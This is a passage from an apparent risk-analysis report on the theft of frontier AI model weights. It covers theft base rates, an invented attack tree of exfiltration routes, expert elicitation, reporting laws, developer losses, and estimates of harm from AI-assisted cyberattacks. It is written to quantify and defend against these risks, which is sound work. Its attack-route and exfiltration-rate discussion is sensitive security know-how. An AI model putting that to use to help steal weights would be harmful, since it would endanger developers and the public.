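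Using a single d also ignores large differences between thieves. Criminals who sell or publish a model reveal the theft, while an intelligence agency has strong reasons to keep it secret. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 80% of OC3 thefts, 30% of OC4 thefts and 10% of OC5 thefts become public. Weighted by the rates in the worked example, these average to the 30% used above. But the upper bounds differ widely by class, at 0.19 thefts a year for OC3, 0.5 for OC4 and 1.5 for OC5. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly informative about criminals and insiders but almost useless for the most capable states, which account for 42% of the thefts in the example.

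### Why old years may not count in full

The count of 20 developer-years gives a year in 2022 the same weight as a year in 2026, although few intelligence agencies would have ranked a language model among their top targets in early 2022. If attempts in ten of the 20 years came at a fifth of today's rate, and defences were equally strong throughout, the record is equivalent to 12 developer-years at today's rate. The bound then rises from 0.15 to 0.25, or to 0.83 if 30% of thefts are disclosed.

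Weaker defences are a reason to give earlier years more weight. Jeffrey recalls that in 2022 Anthropic's security team was himself and one colleague, both part-time, and that it had grown to a few dozen people by early 2024. An attempt in 2022 would have been more likely to succeed, so getting through that year without a theft counts for more than the low number of attempts suggests. An analyst who discounts earlier years because threats were weaker must also adjust for weaker security, and the two adjustments could largely cancel out.

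Recent years are the most relevant but have the least complete records. A theft from the autumn of 2026 may not surface until 2028, if ever. Attacks have also become cheaper. Hacktron's three researchers spent less than a third of RAND's upper limit for an OC2 operation, so the number of people who could make a serious attempt may have grown faster than records can show. The count of 20 developer-years is therefore probably generous, and the true bound is probably looser than 0.15 even before allowing for hidden thefts.

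### Borrowing from other thefts

When so few cases are known, forecasters look for a reference class, a set of similar events with a longer history. Jeffrey offers three examples. China obtained many of the designs for the F-35 fighter through less secure contractors, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. Chinese state hackers took 22 million personnel records from the US government. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group he describes as not far from a band of teenagers, stole graphics-card information and 71,000 employee credentials from Nvidia by tricking people, without using any secret software flaw.

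Prosecutions provide more cases. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* lists a man arrested in 2015 for selling IBM source code, a former Apple employee caught in 2018 on his way to Beijing with self-driving-car secrets, and the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel, convicted also in 2018 of stealing technology from an American supplier.

These cases make it hard to argue that money and motivation are enough to protect a secret from a determined state, but they don't give a rate of theft. Every case is on the list because a theft succeeded and came to light, and nobody has listed the comparable companies that lost nothing. To get a rate, an analyst would have to choose a group before looking at the outcomes, such as all large American chip designers over ten years, and then count the thefts among them. Leaving aside the undetected thefts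 that this count would miss, the rate would probably still be too high for frontier model weights, because they are far larger files than blueprints or source code.

Past espionage provides a separate reference class for insiders. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race to build very powerful AI, assumes that about 0.5% of the leading US developer's staff with privileged access are passing secrets to China. Dean bases this on the number of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. With 1,000 such employees, the developer should expect five leakers. With 200, it would have a 63% chance of at least one, if each employee's loyalty is independent of the others'. But Dean's figure concerns people who leak information, most of whom would never try to carry out the weights, and it rests on one wartime project whose spies often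 acted from political conviction. It suggests that someone on a large staff will probably attempt theft at some point, but it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts would succeed.

### Building the probability from its steps

Another approach is to work out how a theft could happen, without relying on past cases. An attack tree puts the thief's goal, a usable copy of the weights, at the top and the routes to it below, each broken down into steps. RAND's list of 38 attack routes is a natural starting point. Its categories include stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and physical access.

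The steps along one route must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Only one route needs to succeed, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Here is an invented tree for one OC4 attempt:

- Recruit an employee (20%) who can read the weights (50%): 10%.
- Break into a supplier (60%), cross into the developer's network (25%) and reach the storage servers (40%): 6%.
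- Find an unknown software flaw (40%) and use it to reach the storage servers (30%): 12%.

The chance that at least one route leads to the weights is 1 − (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.88), or about 26%. If the thief then has a 20% chance of getting the file out before anyone intervenes, the attempt succeeds about 5% of the time, which is the rate in the worked example.

Most of the reduction comes from the last step, which outsiders know least about. The Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions suggest that the early steps are easy for a competent attacker. Getting terabytes out unnoticed should be harder, but it doesn't require an unusually fast transfer. Dean's figure for stealing weights is 2 terabytes in a month, or less than a megabyte per second, about the rate of a high-definition video stream. Whether that would stand out depends on what other traffic leaves the data centre and whether anyone has capped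 the outgoing connections.

Estimates from attack trees tend to be too low because the trees leave out routes that nobody thought of and usually treat the steps as independent. An attacker who gets past one obstacle is probably good at getting past the next. Suppose that half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each of three steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance per step is 50%, so treating the steps as independent gives a success rate of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The true average is 36.5%, because the strong attackers get through all three steps about 73% of the time. Using a separate tree for each of RAND's attacker classes reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, since attackers within a class also vary.

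Errors in the inputs also compound. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of four steps by a factor of 1.5, the result is about five times too high. RAND's feasibility scores can't replace the expert's figures because they describe an average technology company. An attack tree is most useful for finding the step the answer depends on, so that someone can test it.

### Asking experts in a disciplined way

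In practice, experts will supply most of the probabilities in the tree. Structured elicitation is a set of methods for collecting their judgements that reduce the errors caused by overconfidence, deference and loosely worded questions.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over two or more rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous expert from dominating, but people can still drift towards the middle of the group's answers without being persuaded by the reasons. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has used a Delphi study to estimate risks from AI misuse.

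In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The group then discusses the differences, mainly to find out who has misread the question or knows something the others don't. Each expert answers again in private, and the organiser averages the second set of answers. Its developers tried the protocol in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, on geopolitical questions that resolved within months.

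Performance weighting, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives some experts more influence than others. Every expert first answers test questions whose answers the organiser knows. Experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they claimed and if those ranges are narrow enough to be useful. For many experts, the truth falls outside their 90% ranges much more than 10% of the time. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, re-examined 33 studies by scoring the method on test questions held back from the weighting. In most of the studies, performance weighting beat a simple average.

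That is encouraging evidence for the method, but it is hard to apply to weight theft. The test questions should resemble the real one, and no question about past thefts of frontier weights has a known answer. An organiser would have to ask about related facts instead. For example, Wiz counted at least 14 AI developer platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, and experts who had not seen the count could estimate it. A good score would show that someone knows the state of cybersecurity and the limits of their own knowledge of it. It would be weaker evidence that they can judge what a foreign intelligence agency will attempt. The people best able to judge that may also have classified information that they can't share with the group.

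How the organiser combines the experts' answers can matter as much as which experts they ask. Suppose that three experts put the chance that an OC4 attempt succeeds at 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 5% and the arithmetic mean is about 15%. With two attempts a year, the expected number of thefts per year is 0.10 using the median and 0.31 using the mean. The mean is right for estimating an expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because it includes the possibility that the pessimist is right. The median doesn't reflect how far apart the experts are. A careful analyst would also report all three answers.

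### Workshop polls and prediction markets

Some security professionals have forecast weight theft directly. Dean reports anonymous polls of them at AI security workshops, including one on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. He describes a "strong consensus" that this would happen, which he takes as a sign that current security falls far short of what is needed to stop a state attacker.

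The question covers the whole industry over several years, so it implies less about any single developer than it seems to. Suppose the consensus meant a 90% probability over five years. The yearly rate would then be −ln(0.1) ÷ 5, or 0.46, for the industry and about 0.09 for each of five developers. The worked example assumes more than twice that rate from state operations alone (0.20 a year), so even near-unanimity at the workshop would not support it.

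The poll measures what its participants believed. People who attend AI security workshops know the weaknesses well, but they may have chosen this work because they already thought theft likely. Nobody has checked how accurate their earlier forecasts were. In the AI 2027 scenario itself, China steals a leading American model in early 2027, but this is a plot event that had to be given a date, not an estimate of how often theft happens.

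A prediction market at least penalises people for being wrong. In Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …*, traders bet play money on whether a developer will announce before 2027 that model weights were stolen. About seven months before the deadline, the price implied a 41% chance. The market resolves yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model.

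Because of that wording, the market's price differs from the quantity a loss estimate needs. The market resolves to no if a theft stays secret, so the price depends on how likely thefts are to be disclosed as well as how likely they are to happen. It arguably also resolves to no if an employee walks out with the weights on a disk, since that may not count as a cyberattack. Yet it resolves to yes if the stolen model is a small one that nobody would call frontier.

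Taken at face value, the market price of 41% over seven months across four companies implies about 0.23 disclosed thefts per company per year. The example's rate of 0.24 includes undisclosed thefts, so the market price implies a higher overall rate: about 0.75 thefts per company per year if only 30% became public. The 0.23 figure also exceeds the upper limit of 0.15 that the rule of three gives for disclosed thefts over 20 developer-years. The most likely explanation for the high price is that the market is thinly traded. One trade of 78 units of play money moved the price by almost four percentage points, and the automated trader that placed it estimated the probability at 18%.

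The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Another trader argued for a lower price partly because China succeeds in 2027, not 2026, in the AI 2027 security forecast. An analyst who averaged the workshop poll, the scenario and the market would count some of the same opinions more than once.

### Whether reporting laws will supply the data

New rules require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they define these incidents in ways that exclude most thefts, so the reports may do little to replace this guesswork with counts.

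California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence agency copied a model and used it quietly for research, or a criminal group used a stolen copy for fraud, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. The office will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

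New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone had been hurt, and set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Later amendments kept the deadline but moved the act's text towards California's. To the extent that New York has adopted California's injury condition, its law will miss the same thefts.

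The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the reporting requirement a loss analyst needs. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code names the exfiltration of weights as an example. However, the duty applies to "serious incidents", which the act defines by results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a theft without visible consequences. Reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. Meta declined to sign the code.

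Stock-market rules might reveal more thefts if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, as both plan to. US listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, whether or not anyone was injured. But the Attorney General can delay a disclosure on national security grounds, and a theft by a foreign state is an obvious candidate for such a delay.

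Developers can't report thefts they haven't noticed, even if the law requires disclosure. Suppose the zero-event calculation's 30% chance that a theft becomes public is the product of a 40% chance of detection and a 75% chance of disclosure after detection. If a law made developers disclose every theft they detected, the share of thefts that become public would rise only to 40%, and the 95% bound would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. Doubling the chance of detection, with disclosure unchanged, would lower the bound to 0.25.

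These duties also leave out failed attempts, which happen far more often than thefts and from which an analyst could learn more. In the worked example, each developer faces 6.2 attempts a year, so five developers that pooled their records would have 31 after one year. If all 31 had failed, the rule of three would put the average success rate below about 10%. That bound would cover only the attempts that the developers had noticed, and the average would reflect criminals' success rate more than states'. Even so, an analyst could use it to replace an invented input with a measured one.

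## What the developer loses when weights are stolen

The worked example gives a single range for the developer's private loss from one theft, $0.2 billion to $5 billion. FAIR's six forms of loss provide a way to break that loss into parts.

### The six forms applied to weights

Productivity losses are income and work lost because of an event. The Open Group notes that illicit access to a critical asset doesn't directly cause such losses. Neither does copying weights, since customers can still use the model. The developer loses productivity only if it shuts down servers to look for the intruder or takes researchers off their projects to help with the search. Response costs include the search itself, lawyers and public relations staff, and rebuilding any network to which the intruder may still have access.

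Replacement costs are small, because the developer still has its weights. It may have to replace machines it no longer trusts. If an insider took the weights, it will also have to replace the insider, which easily costs six figures according to the FAIR Institute's *4 Most Forgotten Forms of Loss in a Risk Analysis*. Both costs are far smaller than the cost of a model. A developer might hurry to train its next model to restore its lead, but only the extra cost of hurrying counts as a loss from the theft, because it was going to train that model anyway.

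Fines and judgments depend on the law and on how well the developer protected the weights. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of $65 billion could be fined up to about $2 billion, though a regulator would have little reason to impose the maximum if the company had taken reasonable care.

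The last two forms are losses of future business. Competitive advantage covers the profit that goes to rivals because they now have the model. Reputation covers the business lost because outsiders think less of the developer, for example when customers no longer trust it with their data. The Open Group also lists a lower share price under reputation, but share prices fall when investors expect lower profits, so an analyst who adds the fall in market value to the lost profits counts the same loss twice.

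The developer's loss also depends on who stole the weights. According to The Open Group, insider attacks have typically not led to large regulatory or reputational losses, because outsiders accept that trusted employees are very hard to guard against. A theft by an employee might therefore cost the developer less than a theft by a criminal syndicate, even though RAND puts both in OC3.

### Training cost, income and the price of a lead

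The simplest way to value a model is by what the developer paid to train it, but current figures are rough. RAND's 2024 study cited $78 million for GPT-4. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took about three times as many arithmetic operations for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, and about 24 times as many for xAI's Grok 4. At GPT-4's cost per operation, training would have cost roughly $250 million for GPT-5 and $1.9 billion for Grok 4. The real costs were probably lower because newer chips do more work per dollar, and Epoch AI labels its estimates for both models speculative. These figures also exclude failed and preliminary work. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

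Even an exact training cost would be a poor measure of loss. It is a sunk cost: the developer has spent the money whether or not anyone steals the model. It also does not track the model's value. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150, although Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing to train. If someone had stolen both models in the autumn of 2025, xAI's loss under the training-cost method would have been several times OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had a model at least as good and far more customers to lose.

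A second method values the model by the income it would have earned. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. That figure scales up recent revenue to a full year, covers all of the company's models, and doesn't subtract costs. The main difficulty is that a developer doesn't lose its income just because a copy exists. Its loss is the difference between what it would have earned without the theft and what it earns after it, and nobody can observe both.

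The third method estimates the value of being ahead of rivals. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he calls hastily written, Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but he doubts that they are worth much when free models are only a few months behind. A buyer's price is weak evidence of the developer's loss because the two can differ greatly. The method is more useful for unreleased models. These earn nothing directly, but a rival that stole one could overtake the developer if the model made research five times faster, as in Banerjee's example.

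For a model already on sale, the right measure of competitive loss is the difference between what the developer would have earned without the theft and what it earns after it. The developer's lead over its competitors determines how long that loss lasts.

### What courts award

US courts use versions of all these methods. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can claim its actual loss plus any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty, the fee that a willing owner and user would have agreed for a licence. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice those damages.

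Courts disagree about whether a thief's gain includes the development costs it avoided. In 2020 a federal appeals court, applying Wisconsin law, upheld a $140 million award for avoided costs to Epic Systems, a medical software company whose confidential documents Tata Consultancy Services had taken. In 2023 another appeals court threw out a $285 million award for avoided costs to TriZetto, another health-care software company. The court reasoned that TriZetto had lost about $8.5 million in profits but still had its secrets and could keep earning from them. That reasoning would fit stolen weights if a court could stop the thief from using them, but much less well if the thief had published them.

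A damages award reduces the developer's loss only if the thief pays it. A rival company with American assets might have to pay, but an intelligence agency or an anonymous syndicate almost certainly won't.

### Why a thief can take only part of the value

Weights earn money only when they are run on a large number of expensive processors. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the hardware and the economies of scale. Chinese companies have more processors, but not enough. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer, reports that the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Stolen weights would spare such a company the training run, but the chips it used to serve the stolen model would be unavailable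 for its own models.

Selling access openly would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into any suspicious service. Lawful businesses would risk a lawsuit by using a model they knew to be stolen. A competitor that hid the model inside its own product might escape notice for longer, and foreign hosting companies might ignore lawsuits.

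A stolen model loses value quickly, whatever the thief does with it. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, with earlier closed models for each day from January to late May 2026. The open models were four months behind on average. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher outright.

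The lag gives a first estimate of the exposure window, the time during which the stolen model is better than any model people can lawfully obtain and run themselves. If the lag is four months, a thief who takes a model on the day of its release has four months. One who takes it three months after release has one month, and one who takes it two months before release has six.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI says its method may understate it because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

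A lead can also shrink without warning. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks did not necessarily measure the cyber capabilities Amodei had in mind. A developer whose weights were stolen just before such a release would lose little from the theft, because its lead was about to shrink anyway.

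### Distillation as the cheaper route

A rival can acquire the developer's capabilities without stealing its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy and makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data DeepSeek acquired this way. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes how the firms spread requests over pools of premium accounts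 and hide the requests' origin behind resellers known as "transfer stations".

The dates in the agencies' account contain at least one error or gap. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025.

Analysts also disagree about how much distillation helps. The agencies report that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to that model, while Transformer says nobody knows how much it contributed. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing needed to match a broad range of frontier abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models are also imperfect copies. DeepSeek's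 R1 scored 71.5% on a set of difficult science questions, while smaller models distilled from it scored between 33.8% and 62.1%.

If distillation works even moderately well, a theft costs the developer less than the total business it loses afterwards, because some customers would have moved to a distilled or independently built model anyway. Analysts should not count those departures as losses from the theft. But competitors can't distil a model they can't query, and a developer can make distillation harder by giving suspicious accounts worse answers. The extra damage from theft is therefore likely to be greatest for models that the developer has kept to itself.

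### Rebuilding the range

Suppose that the developer in the worked example earns $30 billion a year from the model and keeps half of that after paying to serve its customers. Its profit from the model is then $1.25 billion a month. Its loss of competitive advantage is:

monthly profit × share of business lost × months of exposure

The table adds the other forms of loss for three possible thefts. All the figures are inventions for illustration.

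| Private loss, $ billion (illustration only) | Secret theft | Middle case | Public theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, response and replacement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fines and judgments | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reputation | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Share of business lost | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Months of exposure | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Total | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

In the secret theft, an intelligence agency passes the model to a domestic company, and the developer eventually finds out and pays for an investigation. In the public theft, criminals publish the weights just before release, and foreign hosts sell access to them. The inputs were chosen so that the totals would match the example's range and median. An analyst who treats the outer columns as the ends of a 90% range would have to defend the claim that only one theft in 20 would cost more than the public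 theft.

The share of business lost affects the result most. Increasing it alone from 2% to 40% raises the middle case from $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion. Increasing the reputation loss from zero to $1 billion raises the total from $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion. A three-month exposure window gives about $0.9 billion, and a seven-month window gives about $1.4 billion. The calculation doesn't include training cost.

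A 40% share looks extreme for a model already on sale, given how many processors the hosts would need to serve those customers. An analyst who thought 15% was the realistic maximum would get about $3.1 billion for the public theft, with everything else unchanged. The loss also depends on the profit margin. If the developer has leased data centres that it can't give up, it loses nearly all the revenue from each departing customer, rather than half. If other customers are waiting for capacity, it may lose almost nothing.

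### How much the developer can lose at all

The shareholders of a limited company can't lose more than their shares are worth. In the example, this cap matters most for small developers. If the company is worth $2 billion, the cap reduces the average private loss per theft from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. If it is worth $10 billion, the cap reduces the average by only about 3%.

A theft could also destroy a company even if the direct losses were much smaller than the company's value. The Open Group describes how customers, investors and regulators can react to one another's reactions until an organisation fails, and cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. If a theft had a 1% chance of ruining a developer worth $100 billion, this would add about $1 billion to the average loss. The example's lognormal distribution assigns almost no probability to a $100 billion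 loss.

The cap most affects claims by people harmed by the stolen model. A court might reject those claims, because under US negligence law a criminal's deliberate act can relieve an earlier careless party of responsibility. That defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and AI developers have publicly warned that states may steal their weights. If a court did hold a developer worth $2 billion responsible for $50 billion of harm, the company could pay at most about $2 billion, and the victims would bear the other $48 billion.

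## What others lose when a stolen model is misused

The theft of a model harms people outside the company that owns it only if someone runs the stolen copy and uses it to do damage that would not otherwise have happened. To estimate this external loss, an analyst can divide the path from theft to damage into steps and assign each one a probability or an amount that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

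### The chain from theft to harm

Other people's losses depend heavily on who holds the stolen copy. Criminals may sell or publish it, while an intelligence agency will probably keep it secret, partly because publishing it would give the agency's rivals access to the model.

A secret copy can still spread if the thief loses control of it. The NSA lost control of some of its hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), attackers used those tools within two months in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that made data unusable on computers around the world. The paper estimates the economic damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

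Whoever obtains the weights must also be able to run them. A model of 2 terabytes, the size in Dean's security forecast, would need at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $75 an hour, or about $54,000 a month. A criminal syndicate could afford this, but most hobbyists could not. Once the weights are public, though, an unscrupulous hosting company can rent the processors and sell access to thousands of hobbyists, so lack of hardware protects outsiders much less after publication.

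The next step is to estimate uplift, the harm that access to the model adds to what attackers could do without it. Attackers without the stolen model can still use free open-weight models, and some attackers get around the safeguards on commercial ones. If a fraudster uses a stolen model to write emails that a free model would have written just as well, the victims lose money, but the theft hasn't added to their loss.

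The uplift from a stolen model shrinks as lawful models catch up. Based on Epoch AI's figures, this exposure window lasts roughly four to seven months. Harm can continue after the window closes, because criminals who find a software flaw in the last week can exploit it for months. But harm may be small at the start of the window, since they may need weeks to build the stolen model into their operations.

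For a copy that spreads, the steps combine into:

chance of spread × chance that misusers can run it × added harm per year × window in years

The harm done by a state that keeps its stolen copy secret needs a separate estimate. Estimates of how much more crime a model makes possible depend on how many criminals gain access, so they leave out this case. The theft adds only one user, but that user already has skilled staff. The state might use the model to find software flaws, enter networks it had long wanted to enter, or speed up its own AI research. The victims may never learn what happened.

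### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

The French nonprofit SaferAI has modeled the last part of the chain. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. These range from phishing by OC1 amateurs, through data theft and ransomware, to sabotage of infrastructure by OC4 attackers and espionage by OC5 states. All the models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, which is close to what stolen weights would give them, though none of the models is about stolen weights.

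Each model multiplies four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the researchers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They keep only the steps whose failure would ruin the attack, estimate the chance that each succeeds given that the previous one did, and multiply these chances together.

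Small increases in several factors can together cause a large increase in damage. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The yearly damage is $200 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, the damage rises to about $571 million, almost three times as much.

SaferAI's researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then chose two benchmarks to connect an AI model's test results to crime. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts answered questions roughly like "If attackers had an AI that could solve this task and all the easier ones, what would the factor be?"

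Human experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses by OC3 groups. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. In each of the IDEA protocol's two rounds, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The simulation for each scenario takes all the factors from one expert at a time, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together, and then pools the results.

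### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage, and AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks increased it further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by OC5 states. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. They also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For example, a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of $1 million to $100 million has a median of $10 million and a mean of about $27 million. Replacing it with a narrow, symmetrical range around a best guess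 of $12 million cuts the mean by more than half. At least part of the fall is therefore an artefact of the method. Unfortunately, the espionage scenario is the closest of the nine to what a state might do with a secret copy of a stolen model.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the AI in the question became more capable. A few very high estimates raised the mean of their combined distribution for total damage above its 75th percentile. In principle, an expert whose answer is far from the others' should be less certain of it and give a wider range. Some did, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked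 the figure for attackers without AI.

Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human experts on the scenario both had estimated. The two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded, and in some cases the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total damage more than ten times larger. For the eight scenarios without human estimates, the simulated experts may therefore have understated the harm considerably.

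The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think comparisons, such as which step of an attack gains most from AI, are more useful than the dollar totals. The risk models also hold defences fixed while attackers improve, which pushes the estimates up. The figures for "current" AI are out of date because the SaferAI team took solving 55% of Cybench as the state of the art. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI models could solve about 93% by July 2026.

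### Adding up the parts or asking for the total

Critics of such models doubt that splitting the question into parts improves the answer. An analyst could instead describe an AI model to the experts and ask directly how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts who think about the total can allow for effects that a product of separate factors leaves out. For instance, more criminals will join in if attacks become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses mount. Experts may also agree on every factor but disagree about the total because they disagree about how the factors combine, which the analyst decided without asking them when designing the loss model.

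Supporters of splitting an estimate into narrower questions point out that these are easier to answer and that people are more likely to understand them the same way. Two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Splitting also shows where the risk comes from, which anyone choosing between defences needs to know. Some older studies of expert judgement found that splitting gives better estimates, but they didn't test it on questions like these.

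Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used both methods to estimate the risk from worms that destroy or lock up data. They believe the main obstacle to building one is developing an "elite exploit", which uses a flaw in widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything, and gives the attacker extensive control of a machine. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked respondents to imagine that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work.

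The split model, which combined attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm and the damage it would do, gave an increase in expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the total directly, their median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year, and their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The split model covers only the first major worm, while the direct question covered all of them, but the results were broadly similar in size, which suggests that splitting the question did not badly distort this estimate.

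The methods agree, but both could still be inaccurate. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom had read an earlier version of the report that contained the split model. Respondents also disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

The worm estimate is unusually relevant to weight theft because it assumes by default that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards, as they could if a thief published it. The median respondents thought the risk would be lower if the model stayed proprietary and safeguarded, or if trusted defenders got a four-month head start before open release. A thief who published the weights would remove both protections. But before using the figure, an analyst has to estimate the probability that the stolen model has the ability in question and lawful open models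 don't. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a model at the level of Claude Mythos would have that ability if used without safeguards.

### Open weights and public access

A developer may already be selling access to the model when a thief publishes it. The added harm is then the difference between what people can do with the weights and what they could already do through the developer's service. Anterola and colleagues estimate this difference as part of a method for comparing AI companies' safety thresholds. For each type of attack they calculate expected harm as

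E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that one succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. They subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it and add up the differences. The result is for a model that the public can use through an ordinary programming interface (API). They then multiply it by a scalar for each way of releasing the model. For a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview, the results are:

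| How people get access | Scalar | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | close to 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

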